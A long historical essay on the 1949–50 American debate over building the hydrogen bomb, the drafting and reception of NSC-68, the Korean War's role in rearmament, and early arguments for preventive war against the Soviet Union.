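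The Berkeley reactor proposal failed within three weeks, partly because Fermi objected that Lawrence's staff had too little experience with reactors. The campaign for the hydrogen bomb was much more successful. Oppenheimer wrote to Conant on 21 October that the Joint Committee had been looking for "something tangible to chew on" since Truman's announcement and had now found it in the hydrogen bomb.

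Teller's reasons for pursuing the hydrogen bomb predated Joe-1. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi, in a letter that Galison and Bernstein quote, "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it." He thought scientists could delay the weapon by only a few years, and that international control would be more stable if governments knew how large the problem was. He had also predicted, in October 1944, that a Super would become feasible a relatively short time after the first fission bomb, with about 100 scientists and technicians. Five years later he told McMahon that all the work so far was theoretical and that even successful experiments in 1951 would not prove a weapon possible, though he still put the chances at better than even.

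McMahon made the longest argument for the Super in a letter of about 5,000 words, dated 21 November, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. His staff director, Borden, wrote the first draft. The Joint Chiefs and Strauss sent their own views the same week. They made several independent arguments.

### The Soviets would build it anyway

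The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Louis Johnson on 23 November that an American decision not to develop the hydrogen bomb would not prevent others from developing it. Strauss (1949) argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that Joe-1 had shown the Soviets were technically competent, and that they had surely known the principle of the weapon for years. He put the development time at about two years, so a Soviet effort that had started some years earlier might be close to finished. He added that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade "a government of atheists".

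Neither Strauss nor the Chiefs cited evidence of a Soviet program. They inferred one from what the Soviets could do and had reason to do. That was a reasonable precaution two months after American intelligence had badly underestimated the Soviets, and McMahon used that mistake effectively. He wrote that some of the Super's opponents had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb but now assumed that a Soviet Super might be a decade away. However, Strauss's conclusion that the Soviets might be nearly done depended on his estimate of two years, which was shorter than the AEC's minimum of three.

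If Stalin's decision did not depend on Truman's, unilateral restraint would gain nothing. A mutual pledge like the one Fermi and Rabi wanted, however, might change Stalin's incentives. McMahon objected that since 1946 the United States had told the world that only strict inspection could make atomic disarmament safe. He argued that it would now be accepting a "mere paper pledge" for a far worse weapon, whose tritium could come from dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find.

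### A Soviet monopoly would be intolerable

The Joint Chiefs called a world in which only the Soviet Union had the Super "intolerable". McMahon wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got it first, but that there was a chance of survival if the Americans did.

He attacked the GAC's view that atomic bombs were an adequate reply. He asked why the Super should be singled out for objection if it could do no more than existing weapons, and how its military value could be doubtful if it was a wholly new kind of weapon. He calculated that a Super that destroyed 150 square miles would equal about 23 existing bombs, and one that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal 143. The figure of 143 is above the GAC's range of 20 to 100. By the two-thirds rule, it implies a bomb about 1,700 times as powerful as an existing one, while the highest estimates at the time were 1,000 times.

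McMahon's dilemma is weaker than it looks. To deter an attack, a country needs to be able to do unacceptable damage in return, which may be much less than the damage its enemy can do. So the Super could be far more destructive than an atomic bomb and still add little to deterrence.

McMahon was more persuasive about surprise attack, which the GAC had not discussed. An attacker with half a dozen Supers could use them on the largest industrial areas. That would free hundreds of atomic bombs for the victim's airfields and ports, and the victim might have little left to strike back with. Owning Supers would not solve this problem by itself, because they too could be destroyed on the runway, but the few bombers that survived could each do far more damage. He did not consider whether better protection for the bombers might achieve the same thing.

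He also tried to show that the weapon would have enough targets. He accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles and that few other Soviet cities would justify a Super, but he listed fleets, armies in the field, oil fields, groups of airstrips and atomic plants too spread out for a fission bomb to destroy. Strauss also stressed the bomb's use against a mobilized army. McMahon estimated that development would cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime atomic project.

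Paul Fine, an AEC official who studied costs for Truman's advisers in December, estimated that the reactors needed just to make tritium for tests by 1952 might cost $150 million. He also found that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would destroy barely more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and factories could produce.

McMahon saw no moral dividing line between one big explosion and many small ones that did the same damage, and he pointed to the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo. Strauss reported that later studies had raised the AEC's estimate of how many Supers it would take to dangerously pollute the atmosphere, from about ten to many hundreds.

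### How restraint would look

Strauss wrote that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". This aim was more modest than the absolute superiority he had wanted in September, and easier to defend, since it required only that the country not fall behind. He compared it with the naval ratios the United States had negotiated between the world wars.

He did not think the Kremlin would believe an announcement that America was forgoing the Super. He also worried that if Truman renounced the weapon and then decided to build it during a crisis, Moscow might read the reversal as a statement of hostile intent. This is a good answer to Smyth, who had said that a decision to hold back was the easier one to reverse, because a reversal might be difficult diplomatically even if Los Alamos could easily start the work.

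McMahon compared disarmament by example with appeasement. He feared that if the Soviets built the Super first, communism would more than regain the prestige it had lost when capitalists built the first atomic bomb. In a further paper of 13 January 1950, the Joint Chiefs told Johnson that the American people and the free world expected the United States to have the most effective weapons. Like the GAC's fears that owning the Super would turn the world against America, these were guesses about opinion, based on little evidence.

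McMahon wanted to build the weapon openly. He urged Truman to tell the United Nations that both the United States and the Soviet Union could make it, hoping that public horror would force the Kremlin to accept international control. He would have given up the Super in return for an enforceable system. He was harsher in conversation. John Manley, an associate director at Los Alamos and the GAC's secretary, recorded on 15 November that McMahon could suggest only an ultimatum that the United States would go on developing the Super until the Russians "behaved".

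### Research that would commit nobody

The government eventually accepted a more cautious argument. The Joint Chiefs wrote in November that the country had to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was possible, if only to plan its own defense. In their January paper, which Hewlett and Duncan summarize, they mainly criticized the GAC. But the Chiefs saw no need for a "crash" program. They asked for an immediate finding on feasibility, studies of how to deliver the weapon, and some planning for production. Bradley assured Lilienthal that going ahead would not rule out a move toward peace.

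Even some opponents of a crash program could accept research on the Super. Oliver Buckley had signed the GAC majority's annex, but by December he favored a thorough study of the bomb's design and effects, though still not an all-out effort. If research, production and use were separate decisions, Truman could order the research and decide on production and use later.

Manley doubted that the stages would stay separate. In mid-December he asked Lilienthal whether the country could avoid stockpiling the Super once it had decided to develop it. The officials who drafted the recommendation to Truman had the same worry. In a passage that NSC-68 later quoted at its start, they warned that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapon. They wanted the government to review its strategy before then.

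### The decision of 31 January

The AEC had advised Truman against development by 9 November, with its commissioners split three to two. On 18 November he referred the question to his special NSC committee. Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met in Acheson's office on 22 December. Johnson and his deputy for atomic energy, Robert LeBaron, treated the Super as a technical matter. Lilienthal replied that the whole course of mankind was tied to the decision.

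The committee's staff got no further. The Defense Department's members said they did not know what the weapon's military value would be, so Manley wrote a 23-page study of the subject himself. When the Joint Chiefs' January paper arrived, Lilienthal wanted to send it to Oppenheimer for a reply, but Truman regarded it as confidential advice. The GAC therefore never had a chance to answer the main criticism of its report.

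Meanwhile the secret was getting out. Senator Edwin Johnson had mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, and the Washington Post reported his remarks on the 18th. In mid-January the New York Times put the debate on its front page. When the Joint Committee questioned the commissioners on 27 January, Smyth and Pike would not say whether they still opposed the weapon. The committee began drafting its own recommendation to Truman.

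Arneson had prepared a compromise for Acheson. The AEC would determine whether the Super was feasible, at a pace it set jointly with the Defense Department, while Defense worked on delivery. Truman would put off deciding whether to produce more bombs than the tests required until the State and Defense departments had reviewed national policy.

The special committee met again on the morning of 31 January. Louis Johnson asked to delete the clause deferring a decision on production, and Acheson agreed. Lilienthal made a final appeal to review policy first, but Acheson thought Congress would not wait. Johnson suggested going straight to the White House.

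They arrived at about 12:35 and left before 12:45. Truman told them that the United States should never use such weapons but that Soviet behavior left him no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not talked about the Super on television.

In his letter to Lilienthal that day, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), Truman directed the AEC to determine the technical feasibility of a thermonuclear weapon, but he did not order production. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) was vaguer, directing the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had asked for wording that presented the work as a continuation, and that wording made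 the decision sound smaller than it was. But the program still fell short of what McMahon wanted. Smyth told the Joint Committee that afternoon that Los Alamos's existing plan for 1950 was about the most the laboratory could do.

### From feasibility to production

The AEC learned on 2 February that Klaus Fuchs was a spy. Fuchs had discussed the Super with colleagues at Los Alamos during the war. LeBaron asked General Nichols and General Herbert Loper what the Soviets might have learned from him, and they concluded that the information could have helped the Soviets significantly. LeBaron told Johnson that the Soviets might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had thought.

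On 24 February Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program", with the support of the Joint Chiefs. Six weeks earlier the Chiefs had seen no need for a crash program. Since then they had learned what Fuchs knew, but not how far any Soviet program had got. Smyth told the special committee's staff on 1 March that he had seen no recent intelligence that justified changing the scope of the effort, and that neither the AEC nor LeBaron's committee had suggested a way to speed it up. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, so he could have given away only the early ideas about the Super, which turned out to be wrong.

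Pressure for production had begun before Johnson's letter. On the day the AEC learned about Fuchs, LeBaron told the commissioners that they should not limit tritium to the amount needed for tests. If a test succeeded, he wanted enough on hand to make a weapon at once. Pike, the acting chairman, asked whether the military had actually stated a requirement for the Super. It had not, because the Pentagon was waiting for the AEC to say what the weapon would cost, while the AEC was waiting for a requirement so that it could plan production. On 10 February Pike told the Joint Committee that the AEC was planning to make more tritium than the tests would need, which went slightly beyond Truman's order.

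Truman settled the matter on 10 March when, on the special committee's advice, he ordered the AEC to prepare for quantity production of thermonuclear materials and approved a test of the principle. The committee had told him that the tests could not be held any sooner and that nobody could guarantee success. If the Super failed, the new plants could make material for fission bombs.

In January Truman had asked whether the weapon was possible, and in March he ordered preparations to produce it before he had an answer. The deletion of Arneson's clause had made this easier, because the January directive no longer contained a promise to wait for the policy review. The other reason was LeBaron's argument that if the country might be in a race, it would lose time by waiting for a test result before building the factories. That argument applies at every stage of a program, and it becomes more persuasive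 as the supposed rival gets closer. Fear of a Soviet lead created the pressure for production more than a year before the first test, though Manley and the drafters had expected that pressure to come from a successful test.

The program soon displaced other work. General Electric's laboratory at Schenectady, New York, had been designing a reactor that would generate electricity and make its own fuel. The AEC postponed the reactor indefinitely, partly because it was poorly designed and expensive. In April the company agreed to move about half the laboratory's staff to work on problems at the Hanford plutonium plant.

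### A design that did not work

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned LeBaron's committee in February that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb in 1940 had been surer of success than his own staff were now. In August, Teller and Wheeler reviewed the work for the GAC in *Status of Thermonuclear Development* (1950) and wrote that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible".

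They separated two problems. The first was igniting the deuterium. They thought enough tritium would start some burning, but they did not know how much was needed, and a large amount could make the weapon too expensive. The second was whether the burning would then spread through the rest of the deuterium or die out. Producing more tritium could not settle this question. A 1947 calculation had indicated that spreading was "probable," but later measurements and corrections had weakened that result, and newer calculations were too simplified to support a conclusion.

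Teller and Wheeler acknowledged that only a small part of the laboratory's effort had gone into these questions. Much of the rest went into preparing the 1951 test, which would show whether a mixture of deuterium and tritium would ignite but not whether pure deuterium would go on burning. The work on burning lacked theorists and fast computers, and Truman could not supply either quickly by issuing orders.

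Further calculations showed that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and that even then the burning would probably die out. Robert Serber, who had spoken for Lawrence before the GAC in October 1949, had already believed that the weapon as then conceived would never work.

Early in 1951, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had done many of the discouraging calculations about the old design, proposed a different way of using the energy of a fission bomb to make fusion fuel burn. Teller changed and extended the idea, and the two described it in a joint report that March. Historians still disagree about how to divide the credit. The new approach removed the main obstacles to the old design, and the first full test came about twenty months later. Foster considered the recent developments so significant that he wanted the special committee to re-evaluate the whole effort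 (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)*).

The AEC had forecast that a hydrogen bomb would take at least three years, and it did, but the bomb that worked used a different design from the one the AEC had assessed. In 1949 both sides of the debate had given the earlier design a better than even chance of success, but it turned out not to work.

The crash program contributed to the success. It brought Wheeler and other theorists to Los Alamos, secured time on the new computers, and gave the laboratory a reason to work through the old design until its faults were clear. Without those calculations, Ulam and Teller might have taken much longer to look for an alternative. Once they had one, the staff and facilities for a large test were already in place. But Truman's order could not guarantee a workable idea, and Ulam seems to have reached his while thinking about how to improve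 fission bombs, work the GAC had wanted Los Alamos to do anyway. The production order of March 1950 is harder to defend on scientific grounds. It committed the AEC to preparing tritium production for an unworkable design, and the risk was tolerable mainly because the same plants could make plutonium.

The new design also changed some opponents' minds. Oppenheimer backed it in June 1951. He testified three years later that the 1949 program had been a "tortured thing" that one could reasonably oppose even if it could be made to work. The 1951 program, he said, was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it on technical grounds.

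## The case for general rearmament: NSC-68

On the day he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Truman told Acheson and Louis Johnson to re-examine the country's aims in peace and war, now that the Soviet Union had a fission bomb and might get a fusion bomb. Acheson gave the job to Paul Nitze, a former Wall Street banker who had helped survey the effects of American bombing on Japan. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze believed that American weakness had provoked the attack on Pearl Harbor. He and a small team from the State and Defense departments sent Truman their report, NSC-68, on 7 April 1950.

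NSC-68 argued that Joe-1 had exposed a weakness that the atomic monopoly had hidden. The United States had promised to protect countries that it did not have the forces to defend, and a hydrogen bomb would not supply those forces.

### What atomic bombs could not do

NSC-68 accepted in chapter VIII that the United States could already strike "a serious blow" at Soviet war industry, but doubted that this would win a war. Even if bombers destroyed every target in the plan, the Soviet government might not ask for terms, and its army could probably still occupy Western Europe. The bombing would help later, in a long war, as Soviet forces ran short of supplies.

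This had been just as true in 1948, but the Soviet bomb made the problem worse by threatening the bases from which the United States would attack. Much of the attack was to start from Britain, and NSC-68 said that the Soviets might soon have enough bombs to make British airfields unreliable.

Chapter IX of NSC-68 turned to smaller threats. If Soviet or satellite troops seized a limited area, the United States had too few soldiers nearby to stop them, so Truman would have to choose between total war and ineffectual protest. NSC-68 predicted that as Soviet bombs made the threat of total war harder to believe, European allies would drift toward neutrality and the United States would give up important positions one by one.

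NSC-68 called for more and stronger atomic weapons to ensure that the United States could retaliate, but said that this increase would not by itself change "the basic logic" of the situation. It reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. The United States could put more pressure on the Soviet Union "for the time being" if it got the bomb first, while a Soviet lead would raise the risk of an attack. Either advantage would last only until the other side caught up, as the atomic monopoly had.

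### From an estimate to a deadline

The CIA projected the size of the Soviet stockpile, and the State Department, the armed services and the AEC agreed with the projection. The figures below are from the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68* (1950). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000) gives the same figures except for 1951, where it gives 25 to 45.

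| Date | Projected Soviet atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–40 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 |

NSC-68 then estimated when the Soviet stockpile would become dangerous. It judged that the Soviets already had more than enough aircraft to carry their bombs. It had no proper estimate of their accuracy, so it assumed for planning purposes that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs sent would reach their targets. At that rate, about 100 bombs out of 200 would get through, enough in its judgment to seriously damage the United States. It therefore called the day the Soviets had 200 bombs "a critical date".

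Much of this was guesswork. Until the previous September, the agencies that agreed on the projection had expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953. They also gave a wide range for every year except 1954, the year the argument depended on.

NSC-68 warned that once Stalin had 200 bombs, the two countries' large arsenals could be "an incitement to war" rather than a deterrent. For the moment, it said, American retaliation was probably enough to deter a direct attack. But the Soviet government might be tempted to launch a surprise attack once it calculated that one could destroy most of the American striking force. NSC-68 held that a police state had a great advantage in keeping such a plan secret.

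Like the surprise attack with Supers that McMahon feared, this danger depends on how many American bombers would survive. The argument therefore strongly supports radar warning, air defense and better-protected bases, but gives less support to the larger army that NSC-68 also called for. NSC-68 connects the two by pointing out that the United States and its allies would still have to hold out and fight a long war after a surprise attack. But Western Europe was weak on the ground in 1950 regardless of the Soviet stockpile, and 1954 had no special importance for that problem. Llewellyn Thompson complained to Acheson, in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, that the draft's conclusions did not seem to "flow logically" from its analysis.

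NSC-68 made the 1954 danger conditional on the Soviets achieving surprise and the United States keeping to its existing programs. Rearmament was meant to push the date "into the future". In a 1993 lecture at the National War College, Nitze denied that he had expected a war in 1954. He described it as a year of increased danger, when the Soviets would have enough bombs to deter the United States from starting an intercontinental atomic war. That is a more modest claim than the one NSC-68 emphasized in 1950, that the Soviets might attack.

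Others soon treated the date as a forecast, and 1954 became known as the year of maximum danger. In May 1950 the columnist Ernest Lindley wrote in Newsweek that the danger would be greatest between 1952 and 1954. By January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, was warning Truman that the Soviets would have complete command of the world situation "by 1953 if not 1952". Ojserkis reports both predictions in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, a doctoral thesis on the build-up.

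### What the drafters assumed about Stalin

Acheson thought that a government should judge an opponent by its capabilities rather than its apparent intentions. But an estimate of capabilities cannot produce a critical date on its own. No one in Washington worried about Britain's future atomic bombs, for example. To treat the date when the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs as critical, NSC-68 had to assume that Soviet leaders would attack when they thought they would gain from it.

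NSC-68 described Soviet leaders as driven by "a new fanatic faith" and restrained only by expediency. It argued that the United States had to assume Soviet bad faith until it saw concrete evidence of a decisive change in policy, and doubted that this could happen without a change in the Soviet system. Yet its conclusions repeated a 1948 judgment that Soviet leaders probably did not intend deliberate armed action against the United States at that time. The two views were compatible because NSC-68 held that Stalin was waiting for better odds.

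Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, disagreed with the early drafts on this point. He thought the Soviet leaders cared first about keeping power at home, second about controlling their satellites, and only third about spreading communism. If he was right, a gamble that risked losing the Soviet Union itself would have little appeal to them, even with 200 bombs. Nitze rewrote the passage to put the priorities in Bohlen's order. But the next sentence weakens this concession by adding that, in the minds of Soviet leaders, this security required "the dynamic extension of their authority". Nitze recalled that he never satisfied Bohlen or Kennan.

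Some estimates of Soviet capability were also too high. NSC-68 relied on an intelligence report of about 175 combat-ready Soviet divisions. Nitze said in 1993 that only a third of them later proved to be at full strength, while another third were at half strength and the rest were skeleton units.

### Four courses of action

NSC-68 offered Truman four choices: continue existing programs, withdraw to the Western Hemisphere, go to war, or build up strength quickly. It argued that continuing existing programs would lead to withdrawal by default, as allies lost confidence, and that withdrawal would let the Soviet Union dominate Europe and Asia and then outproduce the United States. It rejected war, chiefly because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviets surrender and would horrify many Americans and Europeans.

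NSC-68 recommended the remaining option, a build-up that included more spending on the armed forces, more military and economic aid to allies, civil defense, and covert operations to encourage revolt in some of the Soviet satellite countries. To pay for it, the paper proposed higher taxes and cuts in other federal programs. It said that budgetary considerations must give way because the country's independence might be at stake.

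NSC-68 did not include negotiation in its list of options. Ojserkis argues that the drafters left it out on purpose, so that Truman would not think he could choose between talks and arms. NSC-68 itself argued that an agreement reflects the relative strength of the two sides, and that the trend in 1950 was against the United States. It added that Soviet negotiators could keep secrets and had no voters or independent allies to satisfy.

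A treaty on atomic weapons alone looked especially risky because the United States would have more bombs to give up, and Stalin might sign it so that he could attack Western Europe with his army. NSC-68 therefore favored combining any atomic agreement with one on conventional forces, and perhaps with a settlement for Germany, Austria, Japan and Eastern Europe. Until the build-up was well under way, an American offer of a general settlement "could be only a tactic", useful for winning public support.

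NSC-68 even considered what to do if Moscow accepted effective control of both atomic and conventional weapons but changed nothing else. It said the United States would then have to "consider very carefully" whether to agree, though it judged this situation unlikely. It is hard to see what Stalin could have offered to meet these terms, apart from changing his system of government. The paper's warning about an atomic treaty on its own was reasonable, but requiring changes beyond arms control would have ruled out a deal that removed the military danger it described.

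NSC-68 also rejected a public pledge not to use atomic weapons first, although Nitze had leaned toward one in January. It argued that the Soviets would see a pledge as an admission of great weakness and that allies would see it as a sign of abandonment. It added that a pledge would probably not make an attack less likely, since Soviet leaders would pay more attention to American weapons than to American promises. A pledge also required much stronger conventional forces. Rearmament might eventually have made it possible, so Nitze had postponed his earlier idea without quite giving it up.

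### How the report was written and sold

Acheson later explained that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that Truman could make a decision and officials would carry it out. He thought a public official seeking support for a policy had to be simple and blunt, almost brutal, and could not include all the qualifications a thesis would. Nitze told his team to "hit it hard". At a meeting in March 1950 he said they were looking for "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", and the group discussed restating the main points for the public in short "Hemingway sentences".

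Nitze remembered the work differently in 1993. He said the drafters had been writing a thorough secret assessment for the president, and that informing the public was a matter for later. The records from 1950 fit Acheson's account better, as does Nitze's own statement in 1953 that only one per cent of the information in the paper was really secret. Still, the report was written primarily for officials, and it stayed classified until 1975.

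The main obstacle was Louis Johnson, who had promised Truman to hold the defense budget to about $13 billion. Nitze worked around him by dealing with General Truman Landon, who represented the Joint Chiefs' staff. At first Landon would not consider an increase of more than $5 billion a year. He changed his mind after Nitze persuaded him and the Chiefs that they were reviewing all of national policy rather than adjusting a budget.

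Johnson came to a meeting in Nitze's conference room on 22 March, having learned of the draft only that morning. He refused to hear its conclusions, shouted that the others had gone behind his back, and left after about fourteen minutes. Nitze spent the following weeks collecting signatures. Once the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force had endorsed the report, Johnson signed it too, because refusing would have shown that he had lost control of his department.

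The drafters left the cost out of NSC-68, so the signers did not have to approve a figure. Nitze later gave his private estimate as $40 billion a year in some accounts and $50 billion in others, at least three times the existing budget. He gave two explanations for the omission. In 1953 he said that with such a figure in the paper "we never would have gotten the concurrences". In 1993 he said that Acheson wanted the government to settle the policy before working out how to carry it out. The earlier explanation is more convincing, since it is less flattering to Nitze and he gave it only three years after the event.

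### Kennan and the Budget Bureau

Kennan thought that general rearmament addressed the wrong threat. He believed that the Soviet Union hoped to win Western Europe by political means and was not planning to attack it, and that it used its army mainly to intimidate people. He thought that the balance of power was stable and that economic aid had done more for Europe than weapons could. In 1949 he had told Pentagon planners that they could meet the country's needs within the existing budget by creating small, mobile forces for local conflicts, and he once suggested that two Marine divisions would be enough.

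Acheson replied that if the Soviet army did move, the United States could not stop it, even with atomic bombs. In February 1950, after Kennan had called for drastic cuts in the cost of defense, Acheson sent him on a tour of Latin America. Ojserkis believes Acheson wanted to keep him away while others made the decisions, though Kennan did not accuse Acheson of this in his memoirs.

The Korean War only partly supported Kennan's position. It was a local conflict, the kind for which he had wanted forces and the Pentagon had decided not to plan. But by August 1950 the Army expected to need eight divisions in Korea alone, far more than the two he had wanted. The war also made Bohlen less confident in his own view. In July he urged a rapid build-up, arguing that nobody had enough evidence to rule out any move the Soviets were capable of making. He later returned to his original view and blamed an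 "overinterpretation" of communist aims for the hundreds of bases the United States had acquired by 1955.

Nitze had also kept the drafts away from the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed departments' spending plans for the president. William Schaub, a senior Bureau official, did not send his criticisms until 8 May. He thought NSC-68's gravest error was neglecting economic and social change. He argued that people in poorer countries wanted better lives and national independence, and that the United States could not compete for their support with armies and talk of democracy. He also complained that NSC-68 did not define the country's commitments or show how it could pay for them.

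NSC-68 had partly answered the first complaint. It recommended continued economic aid and described military strength as a shield behind which political and economic progress could take place. But it gave far more attention to military strength than to that progress, so Schaub's criticism of the balance was fair.

To argue that the country could afford the buildup, NSC-68 cited the Second World War, when Americans' personal consumption rose by about a fifth even as the government took over a large part of the economy. Leon Keyserling, the acting head of Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, told Nitze that the country could afford $40 billion a year if it raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. Ojserkis objects that in 1940 the economy still had idle factories and workers left over from the Depression, which was no longer true in 1950. Nitze himself had said in October 1949 that more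 arms might mean a lower standard of living.

NSC-68's own figures also leave the size of the gap in question. It estimated that the Soviet Union spent 14 per cent of a national income of about $65 billion on its armed forces, or about $9 billion, while the United States spent 6 per cent of $255 billion, or about $15 billion. NSC-68 argued that the Soviets got more fighting strength for each dollar because their soldiers and civilians lived so poorly. This was probably true, but it made the size of the Soviet lead depend on a conversion from dollars to fighting strength that was very difficult to check.

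### The money before and after Korea

Truman did not approve the report in April. He asked the National Security Council what programs the report would require and what they would cost, saying he would not "buy a pig in a poke". On 4 May he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. Later that month he encouraged his budget director to keep questioning the plan, which he said was not as large as some people seemed to think. He was then asking Congress for about $13 billion for defense, and on 20 June a Senate subcommittee proposed raising the total to $15.6 billion, mainly for strategic air power.

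North Korea invaded the South five days later. In early July Truman dropped the budget ceiling, and on 19 July he asked Congress for an extra $10 billion, nearly as much as the whole budget he had planned. After Chinese armies attacked in November, he asked for another $16.8 billion. The appropriations in the table are from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the shares of national product are from Ojserkis, who puts appropriations for 1951 slightly higher, at $48.2 billion. Spending rose later than appropriations because Congress votes money before factories can deliver weapons.

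| Fiscal year (July to June) | Defense appropriations | National security spending as a share of gross national product |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $14.2 billion | 4.6% |
| 1951 | $47.3 billion | 6.9% |
| 1952 | $59.9 billion | 12.7% |

Spending fell after the war but stayed at 9 per cent of national product or more through 1962, about twice the share of 1950. The armed forces grew from 1.46 million people to 2.36 million in the second half of 1950 alone.

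Nitze was still disappointed in January 1953, when he warned Acheson that conventional forces remained too weak and that a crisis could therefore turn quickly into an atomic war. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office that month, soon chose to save money by relying more heavily on atomic weapons, which was close to the policy Nitze had been trying to end.

### Joe-1, China or Korea?

The Soviet bomb alone did not increase the defense budget. In late 1949, Air Force Secretary Symington argued that Joe-1 made the United States insecure and that the Air Force needed 70 groups of aircraft. Truman kept it to 48, and Symington left in April 1950. Before the invasion of South Korea, officials estimating the cost of NSC-68 were considering an increase of about $3 billion a year, and Ojserkis doubts that Truman would have accepted even that.

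The Communist victory in China also strengthened the drafters' belief that the world was turning against the United States, and it exposed Acheson to attacks from Republicans in Congress. The budget for the following year still fell.

Korea changed Truman's mind for two reasons. An ally of Stalin had started an open war, which American analysts had thought unlikely. And the first American troops to arrive did so badly against the North Koreans that the Army plainly could not hold back the Soviet Union. Their shells exploded harmlessly against North Korean tanks, and one division of 16,000 men had only 8,660 left after three weeks.

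Several participants agreed that the war was decisive. Bohlen wrote that without it there was "absolutely no chance" of such large increases, and Acheson doubted the build-up could have happened if the Russians had not been "stupid enough" to instigate the attack. Truman told Congress in 1951 that he would have raised spending anyway, though by less, but in 1953 he told a journalist that without Korea the United States would have disarmed completely, as it had after the First World War. His behavior in May and June 1950 fits the second statement better. The political scientist Samuel Huntington suggested that Truman privately accepted NSC-68 that spring but thought Congress would refuse to pay for it. Ojserkis answers that Truman was cutting defense more eagerly than Congress was.

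The Korean War explains the timing and size of the spending, but most of the money did not go to Korea. Between July 1950 and June 1953, the United States spent $116.9 billion on national security. The fighting directly cost about $40 billion to $50 billion of that. Most of the rest paid for a general build-up, including new forces for Europe and factories for a possible future war. In September 1950, officials planned to spend more than $40 billion a year until mid-1954, even though they assumed the Korean War would end by mid-1951.

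Joe-1 had its greatest effect on general rearmament. The test prompted the review that produced NSC-68, and planners based their 1954 deadline for the build-up on the projected growth of the Soviet stockpile. When China entered the Korean War, Truman ordered the armed forces to complete the build-up by mid-1952, two years early.

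## The case for war before the Soviet arsenal grew

NSC-68 called for the United States to rearm before 1954. Some Americans saw the same projected growth in the Soviet arsenal as a reason to go to war before then. They regarded the American lead as a wasting asset, an advantage that loses value with time and so tempts its holder to use it early.

Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out their reasoning for ordinary readers. It argued that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater than it was in 1950. The United States would probably go on making more bombs than the Soviet Union, but that would not preserve its advantage. Once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred bombs, it could destroy the centers of American industry, and extra American bombs would add little.

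NSC-68 records two further arguments for war. Some supporters said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its full military force only because that suited Moscow. Others said that democracies probably could not mobilize against Soviet expansion except in the crisis of a war. NSC-68 rejected war but called the second argument "a powerful argument in the light of history".

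### Russell's ultimatum

The most famous advocate of threatening war during the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, often remembered as a pacifist. Russell wanted a world government that controlled all major weapons, and he thought the United States could use its monopoly to bring one about. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would be invited to join. He wrote that if Stalin still refused after being given time to think, war would be justified and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a Western alliance should offer Russia membership on its terms and go to war if Russia declined. He was inclined to think Russia would give in.

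Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions: calling for war outright, threatening war in the belief that the threat will work, and threatening war in the belief that it will fail. He finds that Russell publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that this was preventive war, since Russell made the threat to avoid a war. The distinction matters in judging Russell's motives, but it would have mattered less to Stalin, who would have faced the same ultimatum either way. Russell said in 1959 that nobody can make threats without being prepared to have the bluff called.

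He also lost confidence that the threat would work, though he still supported the ultimatum. In May 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he wrote in a private letter to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

Some writers have made Russell sound more warlike than he was. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a letter of September 1945 as evidence that he was making the same argument as the generals, but in it he wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war on Russia. Russell added to the confusion in 1953 by calling the story that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention, then telling the BBC in 1959 that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it.

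His plan depended on only one side having the bomb. On 3 September 1949, a magazine published an article in which he urged the West to use its temporary advantage to insist on world government, "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had ended that advantage five days earlier by testing its first bomb, Joe-1, and an American weather plane picked up the first debris from the test on the day the article appeared.

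### Generals and a mathematician

American officers reached similar conclusions by thinking about air warfare. They believed no defense could stop every bomber, so the only sure protection was to destroy the bombers before they took off. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country it did not fully trust before that country could become a threat. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) gives this and several other examples, including a New York Times science correspondent who in 1948 wanted to give the Soviets a choice between closing their atomic plants and atomic war.

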